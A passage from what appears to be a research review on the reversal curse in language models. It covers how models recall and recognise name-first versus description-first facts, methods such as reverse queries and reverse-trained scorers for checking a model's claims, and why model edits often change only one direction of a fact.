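The models therefore began with a name in most cases even for description-first facts, where training had taught them nothing in that direction.

One of these answers concerned Uriah Hawthorne, whose name came after the description in training. The question described the composer of the underwater symphony "Abyssal Melodies" and offered four names, including Hawthorne and Xavier Pendleton. LLaMA2-13B-chat wrote that Pendleton composed it and chose his name. The same model correctly named Hawthorne when given an open question with the same description.

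The example also shows that the count is only indirect evidence of how models look facts up, though it is direct evidence of how they write them down. The model picked a name and then copied the description from the question, without recalling anything about Pendleton. English sentences about people often begin with the name, so a model may write the name first even if it found that name from the description.

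Writing a fact first also changed how often the models picked the right name:

| Model | Name first, direct answer | Name first, fact written | Description first, direct answer | Description first, fact written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 64.8% | 56.5% | 26.8% | 42.2% |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | 70.3% | 48.9% | 27.8% | 44.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 71.2% | 60.2% | 28.8% | 47.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 72.3% | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.7% |

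Lin and colleagues stress that the models still scored higher on name-first facts. But the gap shrank considerably, from 42.5 points to 4.9 for LLaMA2-13B-chat. Three of the models did clearly better than chance on description-first facts, even though they still began most of their sentences with a name. The description in the question probably led them to the right name, so the habit cannot be absolute.

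Accuracy on name-first facts fell, perhaps because starting a sentence with a name commits the model to one candidate before it has recalled what any of the candidates did. The reasoning model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained avoided this problem by first recalling what each candidate had done.

The explanation fits better when the question gives the name and the options are descriptions. On name-first facts, writing a fact first raised three models' scores from 65–68% to 96–97%, since they could recall the description from the name and then find it among the options. On description-first facts, where the models could not recall the description from the name, all four scored between 19% and 30% even after writing a fact.

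### The saliency test

Lin and colleagues also looked for the habit inside LLaMA2-7B-chat and LLaMA2-13B-chat. Each layer has several sets of attention weights, called heads. A saliency score combines these weights with their effect on the loss:

I = |Σₕ Aₕ · ∂L/∂Aₕ|

Here Aₕ is the attention weight in head h, and the derivative describes how the loss L would change if that weight changed slightly. A token has a high score if the model attends to it strongly and the loss is sensitive to that attention.

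They measured the scores at the position where the model chooses A, B, C or D. They averaged the scores over the tokens of each name and each description, and if a question contained several names or descriptions, they took the highest average for each type. In the middle and later layers, names scored well above descriptions, both for real celebrities in the original models and for invented ones in the fine-tuned models.

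Distance from the answer cannot explain the difference, because names scored higher whether they were in the question or in the options. Using the highest average cannot explain it either, because that would favour descriptions when there are four of them and only one name. Averaging over tokens is a more serious concern, because a description has about 19 tokens and may have a low average even if its total influence equals that of a short name. Saliency also indicates only which tokens affect the choice, not which one the model uses to look up a fact. The result is consistent with the habit but does not rule out other explanations.

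### Attempts to train the habit away

Longer training did not help. Lin and colleagues trained models on the description-first facts alone for 20 passes instead of three, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed close to 25%.

Lin and colleagues then added a second group of invented celebrities, whose descriptions also came before their names, along with multiple-choice questions and answers about them. The models practised on these questions either during the main training or in a separate stage afterwards, and some versions included a written fact before each answer. The models learned to answer new questions about the second group but stayed close to chance on the original 30. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where the biographies put the name first, practice questions about some people had enabled models to answer questions about others. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the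 models' habit of starting recall from names.

They also tried the masked fine-tuning that Lv and colleagues had used against the reversal curse. It raised LLaMA2-7B-chat's score for recalling celebrities' names from name-first facts from 0.3% to 92.1%, but the model's multiple-choice scores on description-first facts were still about 25%.

This last result fits the explanation well, because the habit relies on recalling a description from a name, and masking had not taught the models to do this reliably. For description-first celebrities, the 7B model still scored only 5.3% on this recall. The 13B model scored 25.7% and also did slightly better in multiple choice, at 29.7% and 33.2%. A stronger test would use a model that has learned description-first facts well in both directions, as the masked models of Pan and colleagues did. If the habit is the cause, such a model should also be able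 to pick the right name.

Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting all training documents to put names first may be the most effective remedy. Based on their results, this would help with multiple choice but leave models unable to answer open questions that give only the description. Models would need training text in both orders to handle both tasks.

### Co-occurrence, options and scoring

The models recognised only the name-first pairs, even though names and descriptions appeared together equally often in both sets. Co-occurrence alone therefore cannot explain the main result, although a model could pick the right option just because it has often seen that name near that description.

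Co-occurrence may still explain part of the failure to recognise answers. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on 20 pairs of invented facts, each pair giving a country's capital and the animal that city was famous for. After training on plain statements such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", LLaMA 3 8B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 70B answered every open question correctly but scored only 58.2%, 53.1% and 42.5% respectively on multiple-choice questions. These questions gave the source and asked for the target, so even on forward queries a model can fail to recognise an answer that it can produce.

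Zhang and colleagues argue that the models had learned which words go together, not what the sentences mean. After training on plain statements, the models gave the correct city about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not". Multiple-choice accuracy rose to 98.8% for LLaMA 3 8B when the training text connected the two names only indirectly. For example, a text might say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and that the capital of France is green.

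They also reset the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values, a few layers at a time. In models trained on plain statements, open answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. Recall and recognition can therefore rely on different changes to the weights, even for the same fact.

This could be why the models Lin and colleagues trained scored 91.5–97.4% for recalling the descriptions of name-first celebrities but only 65.3–74.7% for picking them. It does not explain why recognition disappeared when the description came first, since both sets were plain statements. The habit of starting from names may be only one of several reasons for the failure.

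The choice of wrong options may also have affected the results. Lampinen and colleagues had found that a fine-tuned model favoured names that had been targets in training. That bias could not separate the right answer from the wrong ones here, because all four options came from the same set. However, this choice of options may have made name-first questions easier. Some of the apparent recognition may be elimination, because the model had learned what each wrong candidate did and could reject all three without linking the remaining name to the description.

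The way open answers were scored is unlikely to have created either gap. Lin and colleagues measured what share of the words in the right answer appeared anywhere in the model's response, which is more lenient than the exact matching in the original test. A score of 2.7% therefore means that few responses contained the correct name. The measure is less reliable for descriptions, where common words such as "the" and "of" can count towards the score, but the contrast between recalling and picking a name does not depend on those scores.

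### Book titles and long names

To see whether the pattern was specific to facts about people, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented novels. One was *Nebular Deceit*, about the inauguration of the first president of a Mars colony. Thirty facts gave the title before the story, and 30 others gave the story first. The researchers trained five of the six models on these facts and again tested them with open questions and multiple choice.

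The models could pick the right answers in both directions for title-first books, but not for story-first books. They scored slightly lower on title-first books than on name-first celebrities. Lin and colleagues attribute this to awkward sentences, because they had inserted the titles and stories into templates without polishing the result. If the habit is the cause, the replication shows that it extends to titles.

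Names and titles are usually much shorter than descriptions, so the models might favour whichever part is short. Lin and colleagues tested this with long names such as "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third". The names averaged 21.8 tokens and the descriptions 19.2. LLaMA2-13B-chat picked the right name 57.2% of the time when names came first in training and 23.0% when descriptions came first, so length is not the main cause.

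The habit may come from pretraining text. Lin and colleagues took sentences that mention a person by name from 16,400 Wikipedia articles and used LLaMA3-70B-Instruct to identify their grammatical subjects. In 76.9% of the valid sentences, the subject was or included a person's name. This makes the explanation plausible, but proving it would require training models on text with a different proportion of such sentences.

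Newer evidence suggests that the best starting point depends on whom people write about. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, studied parents and children with four models of 7 or 8 billion weights, including Qwen3-8B. Given a parent, the models rarely produced a child's name. Seo and Lim then gave them 64 candidates for each parent and measured how probable the parent's name was after "X's parent is", with each candidate as X. When the wrong candidates were chosen at random, the candidate with the highest average score was a true child 87.9% of the time. When Seo and Lim scored in the other direction, correcting for how common each child's name was, the top candidate was a true child 73.4% of the time.

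The children in that test all had English Wikipedia articles. Seo and Lim repeated the test with 1,024 facts about well-known parents whose children had no article, and sentences that began with the parent now worked better. Each of these facts links two names, so a preference for names over descriptions cannot explain the change. The reason may be that writers usually make the well-known person the subject. The two sets also differed in historical period and kinds of names, which could have contributed. Because Seo and Lim chose the direction of each calculation, their results indicate which direction works better, but not which one a model would use on its own.

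### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison on newer models with both training orders and both kinds of question. Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same celebrities but asked only open questions.

Calderon and colleagues ran the closest test, using Wikipedia facts. Most of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than forward ones when they had to recall the answer. In multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall and that the models have the link in both directions. This conclusion is less secure for facts that a model has seen in only one order, because the models may have seen these facts in both. The test also does not compare name-first with description-first training,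 since Calderon and colleagues did not train the models.

Other recent work finds that models can recognise answers they fail to recall, but it does not examine direction. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly in open form and asked them again as multiple choice, with the four options in four different orders. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right option in at least three of the orders for 60% of these questions, Qwen2.5-7B for 54% and Gemma-2-9B for 52%. Llama-3.2-1B did so for only 6%, close to the 5% expected from random guessing.

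In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on a specialised subject reduced its score on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, from 65.03% to 43.95%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed about the same or rose slightly. These tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison is weaker evidence than asking the same questions in both forms.

These newer results all concern answers that a model can recognise but not recall. The evidence for the opposite failure, on description-first facts, still comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

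## Checking claims a model could have produced

A multiple-choice question shows a model the right answer among several wrong ones. When a model checks a claim, it usually sees only the claim, which it may have produced itself a moment earlier. Suppose a model learned about Uriah Hawthorne from sentences that put his name first, and it has just told a user that he composed *Abyssal Melodies*. There are at least five ways to check this claim with the same weights:

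| Check | Question or task | Stored knowledge needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the forward query | What did Uriah Hawthorne compose? | Forward | The model may repeat a mistake |
| Ask the reverse query | Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*? | Reverse | True claims fail if the model learned them in one order |
| Judge the claim | Did Hawthorne compose *Abyssal Melodies*? | Forward or reverse | The model may accept a plausible falsehood |
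| Test other candidates | What did each of these composers write? | Forward, for every candidate | The right name may be missing from the list |
| Supply a source text | Does this text support the claim? | None | The text may be missing or wrong |

Asking a model the same question several times is most useful for catching guesses. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) explains that if a model knows the answer, its probability should be concentrated on that answer. Several sampled answers will then agree, while guesses tend to vary. But a model can also be confidently wrong and give the same wrong answer each time.

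The reverse query is a stricter test, because a model given a mistaken title is less likely to answer "Hawthorne". But the model in this example never learned to recall the name from the title, so it would fail the test even though its claim is true.

A true-or-false question contains both the name and the title. The model can recall what Hawthorne composed and compare that with the title, which takes only forward knowledge. But it might instead start from the title, or just judge whether the sentence sounds plausible. Lin and colleagues found that models tend to start from names even when they have learned nothing in that direction, so they do not always use the direction that works.

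Testing other candidates replaces one reverse query with many forward ones, as in Chaudhry and colleagues' reasoning model. It can also reveal a conflict that repeating the same query would miss. If the model credits *Abyssal Melodies* to both Hawthorne and Xavier Pendleton, and the piece has only one composer, at least one of the claims is false.

A model can check a claim against a source text in the prompt without having stored the fact, so direction hardly matters. The hard part is finding a correct text that covers the claim.

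### The cost of rejecting every failure

Checking a model's claim by asking it the reverse question can reject many true claims. In tests that Berglund and colleagues published in 2023, GPT-4 correctly named 1,573 parents of celebrities. Given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity in only 33% of these cases, even with ten tries at each question. A program that deleted every answer that failed this reverse check would have deleted about 1,054 true claims. With a single try, only about 28% of the claims would have passed.

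Losing so many true claims might be acceptable if the check removed nearly all the false ones. Berglund and colleagues did not measure how often false claims would pass, so the table uses four assumed rates. It counts GPT-4's responses for the other 427 of the 2,000 parents as false claims, although GPT-4 may have declined to answer in some of those cases.

| False claims that pass | True claims kept | False claims kept | Share of kept claims that are true |
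|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 519 | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 519 | 21 | 96% |
| 33% | 519 | 141 | 79% |
| 50% | 519 | 214 | 71% |

Without any check, 79% of the claims would be true. Among the claims that pass the check, that share stays the same if false claims pass at the same rate as true ones, and falls if false claims pass at a higher rate.

Failing the check is weak evidence that a claim is false, even when few false claims pass. If 5% of false claims passed, the program would reject 1,054 true claims and 406 false ones, so 72% of the rejected claims would be true. False claims would fail only 1.4 times as often as true ones. Passing would be good evidence that a claim is true, since true claims would pass 6.6 times as often as false ones.

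Davidson and colleagues score a check by how much more accurate it is than always giving the same verdict. By that measure, the reverse check would do badly even if it caught every false claim, because it would judge 47% of the claims correctly, compared with 79% for accepting every claim. It would be worth using only if accepting a false claim were at least two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a true one.

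Some false claims about parents would probably pass a check that asks the model to name the child from the parent. A model that invents a mother for a celebrity may give her the celebrity's surname, and could then guess the celebrity from that surname.

A reverse check would reject fewer true claims from newer models. The GPT-5 scores that Calderon and colleagues report imply that it would reject between 11% and 31% of the facts the model could recall forwards without reasoning, and about 2% to 7% with reasoning. The exact share depends on how many facts the model could recall in both directions.

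### Rebuilding the question from the answer

In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) used a form of reverse query to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They gave a model a few examples of questions and answers, followed by a new question. After it answered, they reversed the examples so that each answer came before its question, added the new answer, and had a model write the question for it. They repeated this step five times and measured how similar the reconstructed questions were to the original. If the average similarity was below 0.91, they classified the answer as a hallucination.

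This method relies on recall from the weights, because the examples show the format but not the fact. The model has to identify a film from its cast, or a book from its author and year. For well-known films, the training text probably gives the title and the cast in both orders. If a fact appears in the training text in only one order, the method could wrongly flag a true answer as a hallucination.

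The main comparison is with SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that repeats the original question and has a model judge whether the new answers support the first one. Each score below is the probability that a method rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions and answering model | Repeating the question | Rebuilding it, same model | Rebuilding it, three models |
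|---|---|---|---|
| Films, GPT-3 | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| Films, Llama-2 7B | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.874 |
| Films, Llama-2 13B | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.842 |
| Books, GPT-3 | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| Books, Llama-2 7B | 0.784 | 0.761 | 0.822 |
| Books, Llama-2 13B | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.807 |

When the same model answered the question and rebuilt it from the answer, rebuilding the question did better than asking it again in five of the six comparisons, but by at most 0.035. For the Llama-2 models, using all three models to rebuild the question added another 0.04 to 0.06. Yehuda and colleagues report that SelfCheckGPT's new answers often repeated the first answer's mistake, so it classified the mistake as true.

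Rebuilding the question from the answer can reject correct answers and accept false ones. If many questions share an answer, the model may rebuild a different question from a correct answer. It can also invent an answer and then recover the original question from it, which Yehuda and colleagues call "hallucinating back and forth". They saw less of this when several models rebuilt the question. Partly false answers are also hard to catch, because a model can still identify the right film from a cast list with one wrong actor.

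*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on eight newer open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 35B. The method's average scores were between 0.71 and 0.74, on the same scale as before. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, scored between 0.69 and 0.72. The models' own stated confidence scored between 0.52 and 0.55, hardly better than guessing.

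Rebuilding the question had little advantage over semantic entropy on questions about stored facts. Averaged over the eight models, its lead was 0.005 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.037 on programming tasks. A model can usually work out the task from a program, whereas the answer to a trivia question may be a single name.

Deng and colleagues also trained a detector on the internal activations of other models. It scored 0.83 on Llama 3.3 70B, while rebuilding the question scored 0.74. A model's activations can therefore contain evidence of an error that is not visible in its answers.

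*Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025) uses the rebuilt question as one signal among several. The model answers once directly and once after reasoning, then infers a question from its direct answer. A detector combines these outputs with the model's internal states. Rebuilding the question still relies on recall, but the detector's result no longer depends on that step alone.

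### Backward checks in mathematics

In mathematics, the prompt can contain all the information needed for a backward check. In *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) hide a number in the question, supply a candidate answer and have the model work out the hidden number.

In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the sum of three consecutive odd numbers is 69, and the task is to find the smallest of them. The model gave the correct answer, 21, in 16 of 40 attempts and answered 23 in the other 24, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues then hid the 69 and had the model work backward from each answer. It recovered 69 in all ten attempts from 21, but got 75 every time from 23.

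They combine the two kinds of evidence as

P(answer) ∝ √(P_F · P_B)

P_F is the answer's share of the forward attempts, and P_B is the answer's share of the successful backward attempts. In the example, 21 has a P_F of 0.4 and a P_B of almost 1, while 23 has a P_F of 0.6 and a P_B of almost 0. The method's answer is therefore 21.

The model has to calculate in the opposite direction, but it does not have to reverse a stored fact, so the method's success is not evidence that a model could check the claim about Hawthorne the same way.

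The gains over majority voting were modest. With worked examples that had many steps, average accuracy on six sets of problems rose from 83.2% to 85.0% for text-davinci-003 (a 2022 OpenAI model), from 86.0% to 87.0% for GPT-3.5, and from 91.6% to 91.9% for GPT-4. One reason is that wrong answers often passed the check; right answers led back to the hidden number only about twice as often. Another is that checking can't help when none of a model's attempts is right, which was the case for 211 of the 505 problems GPT-3.5 got wrong by majority vote. The combined method reduced the other 294 failures to 240.

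*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) describes an earlier method, which has the model rewrite the question and candidate answer as a statement. It then hides a number or, for questions without numbers, has the model judge whether all the conditions fit together. Jiang and colleagues found that this method did worse than majority voting on average for all three models, and point out that the rewriting can introduce mistakes. Their own method is hard to extend beyond mathematics because it is less clear there which word to hide.

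### Models trained on reversed text as checkers

A separate model trained on reversed text can provide the direction that a forward model lacks. In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) trained such a model to predict each token from the tokens that follow it. The model can compute how probable a question is given its answer.

They had Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 write 16 answers to each of 805 varied requests, then used different scores to choose one. GPT-4 judged whether the chosen answer was better than one of its own:

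| How they chose the answer | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| One answer, no choice | 24.4% |
| Answer given question, separate forward model | 24.3% |
| Answer given question, Gemini's own probabilities | 27.1% |
| Question given answer, forward model | 29.2% |
| Question given answer, reverse-trained model | 32.4% |

Scoring the question helped even with a forward model, and reverse training helped further. But these figures measure which answers GPT-4 preferred, not whether the answers were true.

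In a second task, Yerram and colleagues looked for the sentence in a news article that best supported a given line of the article's summary. They measured how similar in meaning the chosen sentence was to the line. When the models scored the summary line given each sentence, the forward model reached 45.0 and the reverse-trained model 53.2. A forward model that scored each sentence given the summary line reached only 9.3.

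Yerram and colleagues say the difference arises because the summary line contains less information than the article. Another likely reason is that the better method always scores the same text, the summary line, while the other compares sentences that differ in length and in how common their words are. Seo and Lim also kept the scored text the same, comparing the probability of one parent's name given each of many possible children. The choice of text to score can therefore matter more than the order in which the model was trained to process text.

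Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained reverse models with 2 and 7 billion weights on 435 billion tokens, and forward models on the same text for comparison. To choose among 64 answers to a mathematics problem, they combine the two directions:

score(y) = P_forward(y | x)^(1−λ) · P_reverse(x | y)^λ

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the reverse model. For QwenMath, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the method raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 16.7% to 23.3%, or from five to seven problems out of 30. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, accuracy rose from 95.6% to 96.1%.

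Yin and colleagues prove that the score favours a right answer over a wrong one if the forward model assigns both about the same probability and the question is harder to reconstruct from the wrong one. The second condition is plausible when the wrong answer fails to account for part of the question. In one of their examples, the forward model's top-ranked answer did not account for a download having to restart. The condition is less plausible when an answer addresses the whole question but gets a fact wrong.

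Both of these scorers read the question and the answer together, so much of the evidence they use is in context. A reverse-trained model also has stored knowledge that a forward model lacks, such as the link from the title *Abyssal Melodies* to Hawthorne's name. Yin and colleagues' model can supply "J.K. Rowling" before "is the author of Harry Potter" because it learned to predict in that direction. They say this resolves the reversal curse, but the model is weaker in the other direction, and the larger version scored 39.1% on TriviaQA, compared with 57.3% for its forward counterpart. A forward model and a reverse model together cover both directions. Yin and colleagues tested the combined score on mathematics, so it is unclear how well it would work for isolated facts.

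### Edits that reach only one direction

Anyone who checks whether a change to a model has worked faces the same problem. Model editing changes a stored fact without retraining the whole model. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested whether such changes also affect the reverse query. (Their paper first appeared as *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*.)

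They replaced true facts with false ones, such as that Paris is the capital of England. The forward query then asks which country Paris is the capital of, and the reverse query asks for the capital of England. A yes-or-no version asks whether the capital of England is Paris. Xu and colleagues used only facts for which the original model gave the old answer in reverse, so every reverse score started at zero. These are some of the results for LLaMA-3 8B:

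| Editing method | Forward query | Reverse query | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME, which changes weights where it locates the fact | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same kind | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE, which puts the edit in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

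After an edit with AlphaEdit, the model would typically answer that Paris is the capital of England but still answer that the capital of England is London. Most methods did not make the new reverse answer more probable, and they left the probability of the old one almost unchanged.

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better, but still failed on nearly half of the reverse queries. GPT-3 had reversed facts in context almost perfectly, but those facts were invented, while these contradicted what the model had learned. In most failures, the model gave the old answer. For example, when the prompt gave Hoagy Carmichael as the songwriter of "Tainted Love", the model still named Ed Cobb.

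The yes-or-no score counts only "yes" answers to claims that the edit should make true, so an edit that made the model more likely to say yes to any claim would also raise the score. A fairer test would include claims that should remain false.

Xu and colleagues found a similar gap when they edited 902 definitions of concepts. ROME succeeded 99.8% of the time in the forward direction on LLaMA-2 13B, but the model accepted the reversed statement only 37.7% of the time.

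In the models Kim and colleagues trained, edits can carry over to the reverse direction, but usually only if the model can already reverse facts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that an edit made from one side of a fact may still fail to affect a diffusion model's answers to reverse queries, even if the model can generally answer such queries. Its method, Multi-View Edit, edits the fact from both sides.

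An audit should therefore test an edited fact in both directions. The same applies to removed facts, although Xu and colleagues tested only replacements. Suppose a company removes the link from a person's name to their home address. An auditor should ask the model where that person lives and also who lives at that address. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that models store the two directions as separate entries, so removing one may leave the other intact.

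The auditor also needs the model's answers from before the change. If the model could not produce the name from the address then, its failure to do so afterwards is not evidence that the removal worked. Failure on open questions does not show that a fact is gone, because a model may still recognise a fact that it cannot recall. Seo and Lim warn that scoring a relation in the direction a model can verify could also reveal memorised relations about real people. An auditor could use the same technique to find facts that open questions miss.

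### Whether training for production leaves evaluation behind

One interpretation of the reversal curse is that next-token training teaches a model to state claims but not to check them. Lv and colleagues attribute the curse partly to the next-token loss, which has no term for whether a whole claim is true or for the reverse query that would test it.

The opposing argument is that a model can check a claim without the missing direction. The claim contains both A and B, so the model can start from A, in the order it learned, and see whether B fits. Checking may even be easier than producing the claim, because the model only has to judge B, not find it among all possible answers. Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice results support this argument, as does Davidson and colleagues' finding that models learn to verify a new fact before they can produce it.

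The reversal curse does not make checking a claim impossible, but stating both A and B is not always enough. Edited models often failed to use a forward link they had learned, even when the claim contained both names. When asked directly about Paris, a model edited with AlphaEdit named England as the country 98.5% of the time, but it accepted the claim that the capital of England is Paris only 30.2% of the time. The edits also conflicted with what the models had learned about London, so a new fact with no competitor might be easier to check.

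The source of a claim also matters. If a claim from another model is that Xavier Pendleton composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and the checking model names a different work by Pendleton, the forward check provides new evidence against the claim. When a model checks its own claim, the forward check mostly repeats the calculation that produced it. A model that answered "*Abyssal Melodies*" when asked what Hawthorne composed did so because that title was probable after his name, and the title will still be probable when the model checks the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

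A model can easily check its own claims in the forward direction, but this adds little. Checking them in reverse would add more, but the model may be unable to do it. The view that evaluation lags behind production is strongest for a model's own claims, particularly those about isolated facts. It is weaker for claims from other sources and for mathematics, where the question supplies the information.

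### Agreement between answers from the same weights

When two queries to the same model agree, the second answer is not independent evidence. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true, and a second query agrees with 95% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. About 83% of the claims on which both answers agree will be true, only slightly more than the original 80%. If the second query still agreed with 95% of the true claims but only 5% of the false ones, nearly 99% would be true.

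Agreement between a forward and a reverse query is probably better evidence for a claim than getting the same answer by repeating one query. If the model stores the two directions separately, a mistake in one need not appear in the other. But the model learns both from the same training text, so if many web pages repeat a falsehood in both orders, it can learn the falsehood in both directions and pass the reverse check.

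A second model can help because it may make different mistakes. *Verify when Uncertain* combines a model's agreement with itself and its agreement with another model. A reverse-trained model can also serve as the second model because, as *BayesPrompt* (2026) stresses, it is trained separately and has its own internal representations. However, the forward and reverse models that Yin and colleagues compared learned from the same text, so they could share any falsehood in it. Catching such an error requires a reliable source from outside the training data.
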